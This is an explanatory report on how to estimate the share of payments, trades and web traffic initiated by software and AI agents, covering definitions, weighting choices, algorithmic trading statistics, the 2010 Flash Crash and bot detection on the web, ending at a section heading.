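# Measuring the share of economic activity carried out by automated agents

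## What counts as activity carried out by a machine

An automated agent is any software that starts transactions or carries out tasks on someone's behalf. The term covers a program that pays the same bill every month as well as an AI system that picks a supplier, agrees a price and pays. Estimates of how much economic activity such software carries out mostly count machine-initiated transactions, which software starts without a person approving each one. Banks have collected household bills automatically for decades, and trading firms were using algorithms to place many of their orders long before chatbots could shop for people. More recently, card networks, payment companies and AI developers have begun building ways for AI systems to choose and pay for purchases.

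The aim is to measure the share of economic decisions and payments already made by software, and how fast that share is growing. Policymakers want to know this early, while they can still act on any harm. No official statistic measures it, so it has to be estimated from records that banks, exchanges, websites and blockchains keep for other purposes.

### Why people look to transaction records

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy newly produces in a period, is a poor first measure of machine activity. Coyle (2025), in *Measuring AI's economic impact*, calls it at best a lagging indicator of structural change. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics, and even then the income gains looked modest.

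Part of the reason is that statisticians have to revise their classifications, rewrite their surveys and sometimes rethink the concept before a new activity can show up under its own name (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025). *Making AI Count* uses the example of a hypothetical table, drawn up during the Industrial Revolution, of what industries bought from each other. The table would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. Measuring that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, statistical agencies do not yet collect transactions data on the AI services that firms buy, and their surveys tend to group those purchases with other software.

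In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, while the effects on productivity and the labour market still appear small. Most of the change may have yet to happen, or it may have begun but not yet appeared in aggregate statistics. GDP cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which is a reason to count something closer to what machines do.

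Such a count is a proxy, meaning it stands in for a quantity nobody can observe directly. An early indicator is a measure that moves before the change of interest appears in slower statistics. A measure can be one without being the other. An annual census of firms' software might track automation accurately but arrive too late to be an early indicator. A daily count of bot visits to online shops might jump months before spending changes but be a poor proxy, because it would jump just as readily when somebody releases a new web scraper.

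Payment and trading records are timely, since payment operators publish monthly or quarterly totals and a public blockchain displays each transfer almost at once. But they only cover transfers between accounts. If a firm's software drafts the contracts that the firm used to buy from a law office, a payment disappears and no machine-initiated payment replaces it. Coyle and Poquiz argue more broadly that efficiency gains from AI can reduce recorded transactions and measured output even when people receive the same service or a better one. Work inside firms therefore needs its own measures, including the separate national accounts for AI that some economists propose.

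### A scale of initiation

Participants in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) had no agreed definition of an "agent". The word covers systems that differ widely in autonomy, intelligence and ownership. Grading transactions is easier than defining agents. Each transaction can be graded by which decisions a person made and which they left to software.

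| Step | What the person settles | What the software settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human purchase | Everything, including the final yes | Nothing, or only suggestions | Pressing "pay" in an online shop |
| Fixed instruction | The payee, and the amount or the rule behind it | Nothing beyond carrying it out | A standing order for rent |
| Program with a set strategy | The strategy and its limits | Timing and price, sometimes quantity | A trading algorithm |
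| AI agent's choice | A goal, perhaps a budget | What to buy, from whom and when | "Keep the office in printer paper" |
| Agents dealing with agents | A goal on each side | The purchase and its terms | Two agents haggling over a dataset |

Direct debits belong with the fixed instructions, though they differ slightly from standing orders. With a standing order, the payer tells the bank to send a set sum at set times. With a direct debit, as defined in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Explanatory notes*, the payee starts the payment using the payer's earlier consent. The software that starts it therefore usually belongs to the payee, such as an electricity company, and the sum may vary from month to month. The payment is still machine-initiated because nobody approves the individual bill.

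The harder distinction is between a script and an AI agent. A script repeats fixed instructions, while an AI agent runs on an AI model and chooses its own steps towards a goal that someone has given it in general terms. A practical test is how much the owner could have written down beforehand. A script's owner could list every payment, or at least the rule that produces it. A trading algorithm's owner knows the strategy but not the minute or the price of each order, and an AI agent's owner may know only the goal. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who asks for the latest book on some topic, as soon as any platform has it, at the best price. The agent works out when and where to search and compares the merchants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes a much looser instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million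 on a retail web platform within a few months, and nobody could list in advance the transactions that would follow from it.

Payment records seldom show whether a script or an AI agent triggered a payment. A $20 card charge looks the same either way, unless the sender labels it as made by a machine.

In the most automated cases, software acts for both parties. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that bargain for their owners, potentially with each other. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, suggests that agents that often deal with each other could form informal agreements, like locals paying at a bazaar.

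Other scales do not match this one or each other, because they measure different things. Visa's scale, as summarised by Munday, starts with recommending products, then moves through payments that the user verifies and transactions under preset rules to agents that coordinate whole payment flows. Automatically renewing a service when usage reaches a threshold ranks fairly high on that scale, though a simple script could do it. The payments company Stripe grades by how little the customer has to specify; at its fifth and highest level, a child's school supplies arrive without anyone asking for them. In February 2026, Stripe's founders placed the industry "on the edge of levels 1 and 2", Payments Dive reported. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades by the role left to the user, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

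For a count of machine-initiated transactions, the only feature of these schemes that matters is whether a person must approve the particular purchase. A purchase still counts if a person observes it without having to approve it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of automatic shopping, has the clearest version, with three levels of authority: don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically. Only the last produces a machine-initiated transaction. The study also uses a finer scale (recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout, purchase) and treats the agent as committed from the cart onwards. That threshold suits research on how far users would let an agent go, but using it to count sales would include purchases that never took place.

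Under the approval test, a transaction counts as human if the customer presses "pay", even if an agent searched forty shops, compared the terms and filled the basket. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, people typically still review and finalise what an agent has found. AI could therefore influence a good deal of retail spending while the machine-initiated share stayed near zero. Measuring that influence requires a separate count of AI-assisted purchases, which should not be added to the machine-initiated count.

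### Fixing the cut-off before counting

Researchers have to state, before looking at the data, the step on the scale at which a transaction starts to count. Changing what counts can greatly change the result. Until October 2025, for example, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. From November it asked about use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes how measured adoption went from about 10% to 17%. The figure rose because firms had started reporting the AI they used in marketing, administration and finance, not because of a rush to adopt. Several early papers had meanwhile taken the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, a kind of false reassurance that an early indicator should avoid.

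An estimate of the machine share of payments depends heavily on whether direct debits count. The *Annual Summary of Payment Statistics 2025* (2026) reports 4.94 billion direct debits in the UK in 2024, and UK Finance (2025) puts all UK payments that year at 48.8 billion. The machine share therefore starts at about a tenth if fixed instructions such as direct debits count, even without any purchases by AI agents, and close to zero if only AI agents count.

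Financial regulators draw the line for trading differently from the approval test. The *algorithmic trading* entry in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covers trading in which an algorithm automatically determines parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Under the rule in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system meets the condition of limited or no human intervention if software makes decisions at any one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. The European Securities and Markets Authority reads the parallel EU law just as broadly. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that an algorithm with any role beyond routing the order or processing it after the trade can be enough, and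 the authority's text, which RegAlert reproduces, adds that this holds even if a human intervenes. A regulator can therefore count a trade as algorithmic when a trader chooses the share and the quantity, lets a program set the price, and then approves the order, although the approval test would class it as a human transaction. Official counts of algorithmic trading may therefore overstate machine initiation in the strict sense, by an unknown amount.

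The cut-off also has to stay the same when people's habits change. Pinsent Masons quotes the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden as saying that "a human in the loop for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic". If customers set a weekly budget instead of confirming each purchase, many purchases would start to count as machine activity at once, even though people were buying the same things with the same software. The jump would reflect a real change, because customers would have stopped approving each purchase, but readers could only recognise that if the cut-off had stayed the same.

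Some edge cases also need rules. It seems reasonable to say that a person who approves an itemised basket has approved every purchase in it, but that approving a budget does not approve any particular purchase. If an AI agent takes out a subscription, the agent chooses the first payment and the later ones follow a fixed instruction. The count should include only payments that settle, meaning that the transfer of money is complete, because counting attempts could make a malfunction look like growth. Munday warns that agents may retry transactions in unexpected ways and generate excessive payment requests.

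### Count, value and value added

With the cut-off in place, the share is a weighted fraction:

share = sum of (m × w) over all transactions ÷ sum of w over all transactions

Here m is 1 for a machine-initiated transaction and 0 for any other, and w is the transaction's weight. If every w is 1, the result is the count share, the fraction of transactions that machines initiate. If w is the amount paid, the result is the value share, the fraction of the total amount paid that comes from machine-initiated transactions.

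In Britain, an estimate weighted by the number of payments mostly reflects small payments, while one weighted by value mostly reflects banks. CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers, accounts for 0.4% of the number of UK payments and 91% of their value, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*. Even within CHAPS, a few very large payments dominate the value, as the average payment is £1.7 million and the median is £4,668. In the 2025 figures of the *Annual Summary of Payment Statistics*, direct debits outnumber CHAPS payments by more than ninety to one (5.03 billion against 53 million), but CHAPS moves about sixty times as much money (£94 trillion against £1.53 trillion).

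Measuring activity by the number of transactions or by their value can mislead. The number rises when people split the same spending into more payments. UK Finance attributes an earlier surge in the number of British payments mostly to such splitting, together with new working and travel patterns, and saw no meaningful increase in consumption behind it. Munday expects agents to lead to more and smaller transactions. Total value can swing with the business of a handful of institutions. The choice of weight also matters in surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, but the figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

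Neither share is a share of GDP. Turnover adds up every payment, whereas GDP adds up value added, which is each producer's sales minus the inputs it bought from others. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the loaf for $4. Turnover is $7. Value added is $1 + $1 + $2 = $4, the price of the loaf. If the baker's software reorders flour by itself, machines have started $2 of the $7, or 29% of turnover. The machine share of value added is harder to calculate, because the software only decided to buy the flour, and the flour's value came from growing and milling, which may have involved no automation. An analyst would need a rule that credits production to the purchase that prompted it, and payment records do not contain the information needed to apply such a rule.

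Long supply chains can make turnover several times larger than GDP, and trades in existing assets can inflate it almost without limit. When an old share sells for $9,000, GDP includes only what the broker or dealer charges, because the sale produces nothing else. The share can be sold again a minute later. Loans, repayments and transfers between a company's own accounts add to turnover in the same way. CHAPS alone settles the equivalent of annual UK GDP every nine working days, or about 28 times a year. In the second quarter of 2026, payments for securities in CREST, the UK's settlement system for shares and bonds, averaged £478 billion a day, compared with £412 billion for CHAPS, according to the Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes*.

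A total of machine-initiated payments divided by GDP is not a share, and can exceed 100%. British direct debits add up to roughly half of UK GDP, but they don't pay for half of what Britain produces, because many of them settle bills between businesses or repay debts. Stripe describes the $1.9 trillion that businesses ran through it in 2025 as equivalent to about 1.6% of global GDP. This is a fair comparison of size, but it doesn't mean that 1.6% of the world's production passed through Stripe. It is safer to divide machine-initiated payments by all payments of the same kind, and to report the result both with and without trades in existing assets.

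### A worked example

An invented economy in which 1,000 transactions take place shows how far apart these choices can pull the answer.

| Kind of transaction | Number | Amount of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-agent payments | 600 | $0.01 | $6 |
| Direct debits | 100 | $80 | $8,000 |
| Algorithmic trades | 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| Human purchases | 290 | $40 | $11,600 |
| All | 1,000 | | $109,606 |

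If no person approved any of the ten trades, machines started 710 of the 1,000 transactions (600 + 100 + 10), or 71%. By value, they started $98,006 of $109,606, or 89.4%. Without the trades, which only moved existing assets around, the share by value falls to 40.8% ($8,006 of $19,606). If only AI agents count, the share of all transactions is 60% by number and 0.005% by value ($6 of $109,606).

All of these figures are correct, so a writer could choose whichever one supports their argument. Moving the cut-off just above direct debits, so that software must choose at least the time or the price, gives a machine share of 61% by count and 82.1% by value, but only 0.03% by value without the trades. With the original cut-off, valuing each trade at an assumed broker's fee of $9, as a rough step towards what GDP would include, gives a machine share of 41.1%, almost the same as leaving the trades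 out.

For an early indicator, the level matters less than what makes it change. The next table shows the effect of three changes, each made separately: the number of tiny AI-agent payments doubles, the number of trades doubles, or people hand a tenth of their own purchases (29 of the 290) to AI agents that buy without asking.

| Share | At the start | Tiny payments double | Trades double | A tenth of human purchases move to AI agents |
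|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines, by count | 71% | 81.9% | 71.3% | 73.9% |
| All machines, by value | 89.4% | 89.4% | 94.2% | 90.5% |
| All machines, by value without trades | 40.8% | 40.9% | 40.8% | 46.8% |
| AI agents, by count | 60% | 75% | 59.4% | 62.9% |
| AI agents, by value without trades | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 5.9% |

Policymakers would surely most want to know about household purchases moving to AI agents. That shift raises the AI agents' count share by about three percentage points, while six dollars' worth of extra tiny payments raises it by fifteen. A busy day on the stock exchange raises the overall value share far more than the household shift does. Only the AI agents' share of value, excluding stock trades, rises sharply with the shift, growing almost two-hundredfold.

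That measure is also the most sensitive of the five to labelling errors, because it counts only $6. If a detector mislabels one $40 human purchase as an AI agent's, the share rises from 0.03% to 0.23%, nearly eight times its true level.

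## The share of financial trading done by algorithms

Financial exchanges have the longest official record of software choosing when to trade and at what price. Orders reach an electronic exchange as messages with fixed fields for details such as price and quantity, so an exchange can add a field recording whether a machine sent the order. Where that field does not exist, analysts either count all activity by firms that specialise in fast automated trading or look for behaviour too quick for a person. For the same shares in the same month, the first method gave an estimate of 24% and the second 43%.

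### Tags on orders

CME Group runs the largest futures exchanges in the United States. A future is a contract to buy or sell something, such as oil, a currency or a basket of shares, at a set price on a later date. Since 5 June 2011, traders have had to mark every order on CME Group's electronic platform as manual or automated, according to the company's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012). The mark, usually called tag 1028 after the message field it goes in, is self-declared. The exchange can check it afterwards because firms must keep a log of their messages for at least five years.

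CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as manual only if a person enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole of it goes to the exchange at once. If a trader types in an order for 500 contracts and an execution algorithm feeds it into the market in small pieces, every piece counts as automated. A person decided to buy and the program chose when, so these orders sit with the trading algorithms in the middle of the scale of initiation, well short of an AI agent that decides what to buy.

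ICE Futures U.S., a rival exchange, has required the same tag since October 2022. ICE's *Tag 1028 ("Manual Order Indicator") Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) exempts mass quotes, which are messages that update many prices at once and in practice come from software, so a count of automated orders based on the tag could miss them. Under the same rules, orders from the exchange's own web page or mobile app are automatically marked manual, and users cannot change the mark. An AI agent that placed orders by clicking through the web page on its own would therefore be recorded as a human trader.

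Since 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has required firms to flag orders generated by algorithms and to identify which algorithm generated each one. Supervisors can use these records to follow a single program over time, which they could not do if orders were marked only as algorithmic or not.

### American futures, 2012 to 2018

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, has used CME's tag to produce a long series. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), a paper by two CFTC staff members, sorts CME's trading volume from November 2012 to October 2018 into automated trades, manual trades on the electronic platform, and trades made off the platform, either in the old trading pits or by private negotiation. Volume is the number of contracts, so a contract on corn counts as much as one on interest rates,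 although the amounts of money they represent differ widely. The result is therefore not strictly a count share or a value share.

They compared the two years to October 2016 with the two years to October 2018. The automated share rose in every major group.

| Futures group | Automated, 2014–16 | Automated, 2016–18 | Group's part of all volume, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 9% |
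| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 4% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 16% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 48% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% | 16% |
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% | 6% |

Across all groups, automated trading made up about 65% of volume in the earlier period and 70% in the later one. The jump in metals is the most striking, but metals were a small part of the market. The automated share changed most in the groups where people still did about half the trading, and barely changed in foreign exchange, where machines already did most of it.

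Haynes and Roberts also recorded who was on each side of a trade. The figures below are percentages of total volume for a few of the busiest contracts, with the earlier period first. Off-platform trades make up the small remainder.

| Contract | Machine with machine | Machine with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 77.7 → 80.0 | 18.8 → 17.1 | 2.9 → 2.3 |
| S&P 500 (E-mini) | 50.6 → 55.3 | 39.3 → 35.1 | 9.9 → 8.9 |
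| Nasdaq-100 (E-mini) | 60.1 → 54.4 | 33.9 → 39.1 | 5.2 → 5.8 |
| Crude oil | 38.1 → 49.9 | 44.5 → 39.0 | 14.2 → 9.0 |
| Live cattle | 22.1 → 37.0 | 47.9 → 46.7 | 27.5 → 16.0 |
| Corn | 23.1 → 29.0 | 45.1 → 46.9 | 27.1 → 20.4 |

This split shows that the phrase "share of trading done by machines" is ambiguous. Over the two years measured, machines were on both sides of 55% of the volume in S&P 500 futures and on at least one side of 90%. The headline automated share, 73%, is the machines' share of all sides: all of the machine–machine volume plus half of the mixed volume (55.3 + 35.1 ÷ 2 = 72.9). Counting sides is sensible because each order has one sender, who either did or did not approve it, but a writer could cite the 90% figure to make the share look larger.

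The table's split of trading volume by whether machines were on both sides, one side or neither adds little information, because an analyst can estimate it closely from the automated share alone. Machines accounted for about 54% of electronic corn trading in 2016–18. If buyers and sellers had been matched at random, both would have been machines in about 30% of electronic volume, only one in 50%, and neither in 21%. The actual figures were 30%, 49% and 21%. In S&P 500 futures, machines traded with each other slightly more often than random matching would predict, in 56% of electronic volume rather than 54%.

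Human–human trading mostly shrank by more than mixed trading did, and Haynes and Roberts infer that most of the growth in automated trading came either from manual traders switching to automated systems or from already-automated firms trading more. Only the switching would count as adoption, and the published shares do not separate these two sources of growth.

The automated share also changes for reasons unrelated to adoption. Manual trading picks up each time a contract nears expiry and holders move their positions to the next one, so the daily share rises and falls on a regular cycle. Trades that pair two contracts are much more often manual than simple purchases and sales. In S&P 500 futures, machines accounted for 77% of the volume in simple trades and 32% in paired ones. A change in the mix of trades can therefore change the automated share even if adoption stays the same. In Nasdaq-100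 futures, the automated share fell from 77.1% to 74.0% while total volume grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts. Most of the change happened in the first half of 2017.

The automated share is higher when measured by number of trades than by volume. A companion study of 30 futures contracts, summarised by CFTC (2019), found that automated orders are smaller than manual ones. According to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*, livestock was the only market in that study where less than 70% of trades were automated. By volume, Haynes and Roberts put the automated share at 67.6% for metals and 66.5% for energy. The studies cover different contracts and slightly different years, so order size may not explain the whole gap.

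The series is good evidence of how automation spread through a market that already had the technology, but it ends in October 2018, so it is a poor measure of the share today.

### Sorting by firm or by behaviour

Without a tag, researchers have mostly tried to measure high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading. A high-frequency trader uses the firm's own money, holds positions very briefly, cancels many orders moments after sending them, and aims to end the day with no net position. MiFID II's definition requires that the system decide on orders without human intervention in individual trades, a condition close to the approval test, so high-frequency trading is machine-initiated almost by definition. The category leaves out slower algorithms, including most of those that execute large orders for pension funds and other investors, so the machine share of trading is at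 least as large as the high-frequency share.

Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) measured high-frequency trading in two ways in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014). Both methods used the same order records, which covered 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. The first listed the firms whose main business was high-frequency trading and counted all their trades. The second used order lifetime, the time between sending an order and changing or cancelling it, and counted a firm's trading in a stock if its orders in that stock were short-lived enough.

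The firm list gave 24% of the value traded and the lifetime method 43%. Their breakdown by type of firm makes it possible to lay the two results over each other:

| Share of value traded | Specialist firms | Banks and other firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived orders | 19% | 24% | 43% |
| Longer-lived orders | 5% | 52% | 57% |
| All orders | 24% | 76% | 100% |

The methods agree on only 19% of the value. Investment banks account for nearly all of the difference, making up 22 of the 24 points in the top middle cell. A large bank may have both a high-frequency trading desk and brokers who work slowly through clients' orders. The firm list excludes the whole bank, so it misses the high-frequency desk. If the bank's orders in a stock look fast enough, the lifetime method counts all of its trading in that stock, including the slow client orders. Bouveret and colleagues therefore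 treat 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a probable upper bound.

Speed alone would not have shown which firms belonged on the list. The specialists were generally faster. Forty percent of their orders lasted less than 0.2 seconds, compared with less than 5 seconds for the same share of the banks' orders. But the fastest quarter of the banks could change or cancel orders faster than the typical specialist.

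The specialist firms' measured share depended as much on the unit counted as on the method. They accounted for 24% of the value traded, 30% of the trades and 58% of the orders. An analyst with only order messages would have estimated their share at more than double their share of value traded, because so many of their orders never led to a trade.

If order lifetime is used as a long-running indicator, a fixed cut-off in milliseconds will make the measured share rise as computers get faster, even if nobody changes strategy. A relative cut-off, such as being quicker than the median order on the exchange, avoids that problem but can hide a general move towards faster trading. The list of firms also goes out of date as specialists enter the business or route their orders through a broker who does not report them as clients.

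The 19-point gap between the methods is larger than the biggest two-year change in the American series, which was 13.5 points in metals. Combining estimates from studies that use different methods can therefore show a large rise or fall in algorithmic trading even if its actual share hasn't changed.

### India's monthly figures

The best public source of current numbers is the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE), the largest derivatives exchange in the world by number of contracts. The NSE breaks down its turnover by the route each order took. Traders can send orders from a phone, an internet account or a broker's terminal, and some rent space for their own servers beside the exchange's computers, which is called colocation.

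*NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026), a summary on an Indian trading forum, reports that in April and May 2026 combined, colocated servers accounted for a record 43.4% of turnover in the cash market, where investors buy and sell shares outright. This figure is an imperfect measure of the share traded by algorithms. Brokers who serve ordinary clients also rent colocation space, which is why Bouveret and colleagues found that colocation overstated high-frequency trading in Europe. Algorithms can also run on servers elsewhere, so the figure may well understate algorithmic trading as a whole.

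*Market Pulse* (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) reports the colocated share and the algorithmic share of the exchange's futures and options trading separately, so the two can be compared. The Indian financial year runs from April to March.

| Share of turnover | Algorithms, 2014–15 | Algorithms, 2019–20 | Algorithms, 2024–25 | Algorithms, April–June 2026 | Colocated, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
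| Index futures | 39% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 39% |
| Stock futures | 39% | 55% | 72% | 73% | 51% |
| Index options | 57% | 65% | 62% | 58% | 50% |
| Stock options | 49% | 60% | 68% | 69% | 64% |

The algorithmic share exceeds the colocated share by 5 to 22 percentage points. If the gap were similar in the cash market, algorithms would carry out 48% to 65% of its turnover. This is a rough guess, since the cash market attracts a different mix of traders, but its colocated share of 43% probably understates algorithmic trading.

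Index options show why an indicator for policymakers needs the amount algorithms trade as well as their share, since a fault in an algorithm does damage in proportion to the amount it trades. Over the five years to March 2025, algorithms' share of turnover fell by three points, but the amount they traded rose twelvefold, from roughly 7 trillion rupees a year to 84 trillion. Human trading also grew, and total annual turnover, measured by the prices paid for the options, rose from about 11 trillion rupees to 136 trillion. Algorithms' share peaked at 65% among the years shown and then slipped to 58%, while orders from mobile phones rose from about 9% of turnover in 2019–20 to 31% in the spring of 2026. In the cash market, NSE (2026) puts mobile platforms at more than a fifth of turnover.

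A small number of very active traders account for most of the trading behind both the Indian and the American figures. In India, 0.3% of active investors each traded more than 100 million rupees in June 2026. Together they accounted for 79.5% of cash turnover, and firms trading with their own money were the largest group among them. In S&P 500 futures, 424 accounts supplied at least 0.5% of a day's volume on at least one day in 2016–18. On the days they did so, they produced more than half of the contract's volume, nearly all of it through automated trading.

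Looking at small accounts separately would better show how automation spreads beyond the biggest firms, because the overall share also reflects changes in those firms' trading. In S&P 500 futures, the automated share of small accounts' volume rose modestly between the two periods, from about 43% to 47%.

### How much of it is AI

None of these series distinguishes a fixed rule from an AI model. Tag 1028 has the same value for an automated order whether it comes from a ten-line script or from an AI agent that reads the news and chooses its own strategy. If automated trading firms replaced their fixed rules with AI agents, the measured automated share would not change.

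The most direct recent evidence comes from ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey that 728 European financial firms answered in the third quarter of 2025. The firms described 836 uses of AI, of which 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Most of the rest were office tasks such as summarising documents, processing data and writing code. About 17% involved AI agents, meaning language models with access to tools that could run code, search the internet or place trades. The firms put 5% of all uses in the most autonomous category, with no human in the loop.

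The 13 trading uses among the survey's 836 AI uses don't show that AI places only 1.6% of trades, because a single use at a large trading firm might cover millions of orders a day. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that the survey asked each firm for no more than three principal uses, so a firm with many could have left trading off its list. The sample also underrepresents the firms most relevant to this question. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the respondents, and a third of the firms had ten employees or fewer. Only eight were in the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's biggest high-frequency traders.

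ESMA (2026) itself gave a different impression in February, when it announced its supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading and cited the extended use of AI in such trading as a reason to cover the technology. The two statements are compatible, because AI could be common among the few hundred firms that do most algorithmic trading and still be rare among European financial firms in general. The survey is also more than a year old and may be out of date, since AI agents are changing quickly.

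Exchanges and regulators could get a better count by extending their existing reporting systems. CME and ICE could add a third value to the tag to mark orders from a system that picks its own strategy, and European supervisors could ask firms which of their already identified algorithms run on AI models. Firms would disagree about which systems qualify, just as they disagree about the word "agent", but even a rough split would provide a baseline for measuring change.

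### The share as an early sign

Exchanges can produce trading figures daily, at almost no cost, and can discipline firms that mislabel their orders. However, the figures can be used to warn of only a narrow range of problems.

Algorithms' share of trading has little room left to rise in the most automated markets. It had reached 84.4% in currency futures by 2018 and could gain at most another 16 points. The practical ceiling may be lower than 100%, because some people want to trade for themselves. In Indian stock futures, the share rose from 39% to 72% in ten years and has since stayed between 72% and 74%. A share that has levelled off like this would stay flat even if the algorithms and their capabilities changed completely.

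The figures also mostly count resales of existing assets, which add to turnover but hardly at all to output. Automated futures trading is an extreme case. Haynes and Roberts find that, for many contracts, the typical holding period for automated volume is far less than a day and often under a minute.

As a historical record, though, the series measures how fast automation spread, which the newer proxies do not. The automated share of American futures trading rose by between two and three percentage points a year overall, and by nearly seven in metals, the fastest group. In Indian stock futures, it rose by an average of a little over three points a year for a decade. In these markets, the technology worked, the incentive was strong and no consumer had to be persuaded. A rise of ten points in a year in AI agents' share of some ordinary market would be faster than any of these.

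### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices and stock-index futures fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission traced the start to one large investor, who used an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

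Nobody could have looked up the automated share that morning, because CME did not require the tag until thirteen months later. But orders already carried an identifier for the person or team responsible, with separate rules for automated systems, according to a CME Group paper from June 2010. The exchange could therefore have worked out at least a rough share.

The automated share probably would not have helped. Judging by the later record, it would have been high and rising slowly in May 2010, as in the months before and after. The companion study to Haynes and Roberts compared automation with price swings directly. Automation rose steadily each year from 2013 to 2018, but the CFTC noted that the volatility of end-of-day prices did not follow the same trend. End-of-day prices miss most of a crash that reverses within the hour, so this finding offers limited reassurance, but it is still evidence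 against using the level of automation to gauge danger.

6 May was unusual because of the design of one program and the way others reacted to it. The same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. In May the sale took about twenty minutes. The automated share of trading across the whole market would hardly reflect this difference. It would also hardly reflect a faulty program at a single firm, such as the one that lost Knight Capital $420 million in August 2012, by Bouveret and colleagues' figure.

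A measure of how much high-frequency traders were trading with each other would have come closer to giving a warning. In one 14-second stretch, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An exchange could watch for this pattern of huge volume with almost no net buying. The warning would have come seconds ahead, in time for an automatic halt but not for regulators to meet. An automatic five-second pause in CME's own system did stop the fall in futures. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* later argued that safeguards designed around human judgement and human speeds needed to be re-examined, which is a case for building the response into the market in advance.

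## The share of web traffic that comes from bots

Bots, the automated agents that send requests to websites, range from short scripts to AI agents that shop for someone. Their share of web traffic is probably the most widely quoted figure for machine activity. It measures economic activity less directly than the trading figures do, because a visit to a web page, unlike a trade, usually doesn't move money. In June 2026, bots made about 57% of requests for web pages and about 35% of all requests on the network of Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for millions of websites.

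### How a network operator recognises a bot

To load a page, image or other file, a program sends a request to a web server. The request includes a line of text, called the user agent, that gives the program's name. For example, OpenAI collects training data with a crawler (a bot that copies large numbers of web pages) named GPTBot. Any program can send any name, so the site's operator may also check whether the request came from an internet address that OpenAI uses. Cloudflare warns that addresses are imperfect evidence too, since several services can share them and they change over time.

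These checks can't detect a bot that uses the name of an ordinary browser. Cloudflare therefore also scores requests from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person), and its *Bot scores* describes the checks behind the score. One compares the request's fingerprint, meaning the technical details it reveals about the program that sent it, with a database of known fingerprints, and a confident match scores 1. Another runs a small invisible script to detect browsers that software controls without an open window. A machine-learning model produces most of the other scores from the request's headers, browser signals and the pattern of the session. A cookie links a visitor's requests, so a single odd click is less likely to get a person labelled a bot.

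For its public statistics, Cloudflare counts requests that score 1 to 29 as bots and those that score 30 to 99 as human, under the rule in its *Bot classes*. A request that scores 30 counts as fully human, however uncertain the classification. Cloudflare also warns customers that scores can shift as it retrains the model.

A change in how traffic is labelled may have raised the measured bot share in September 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, puts the bot share of all requests at 35.2% for 1–23 September and 39.6% for the last week of the month. The share had risen by only about five points over the previous year. It jumped on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which TechnologyChecker thinks looks more like a change in labelling than a change in behaviour. Anyone using the daily figure as an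 early warning would probably have had a false alarm.

A company that wants websites to recognise its bot can use a stronger method, a cryptographic signature. The company publishes a public key and has its bot sign each request with a matching secret key. Websites check the signature with the public key, and an impostor who copies the bot's name can't produce a valid one. Cloudflare supports one such system, Web Bot Auth. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) distinguishes verified bots, which prove their identity by signature or address, from signed agents, which an end user controls and which must sign their requests.

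A signature is the web's closest equivalent to the tag on a futures order. But signing is voluntary, and a signature identifies the software without showing whether a person approved what it did.

### Page requests and all requests

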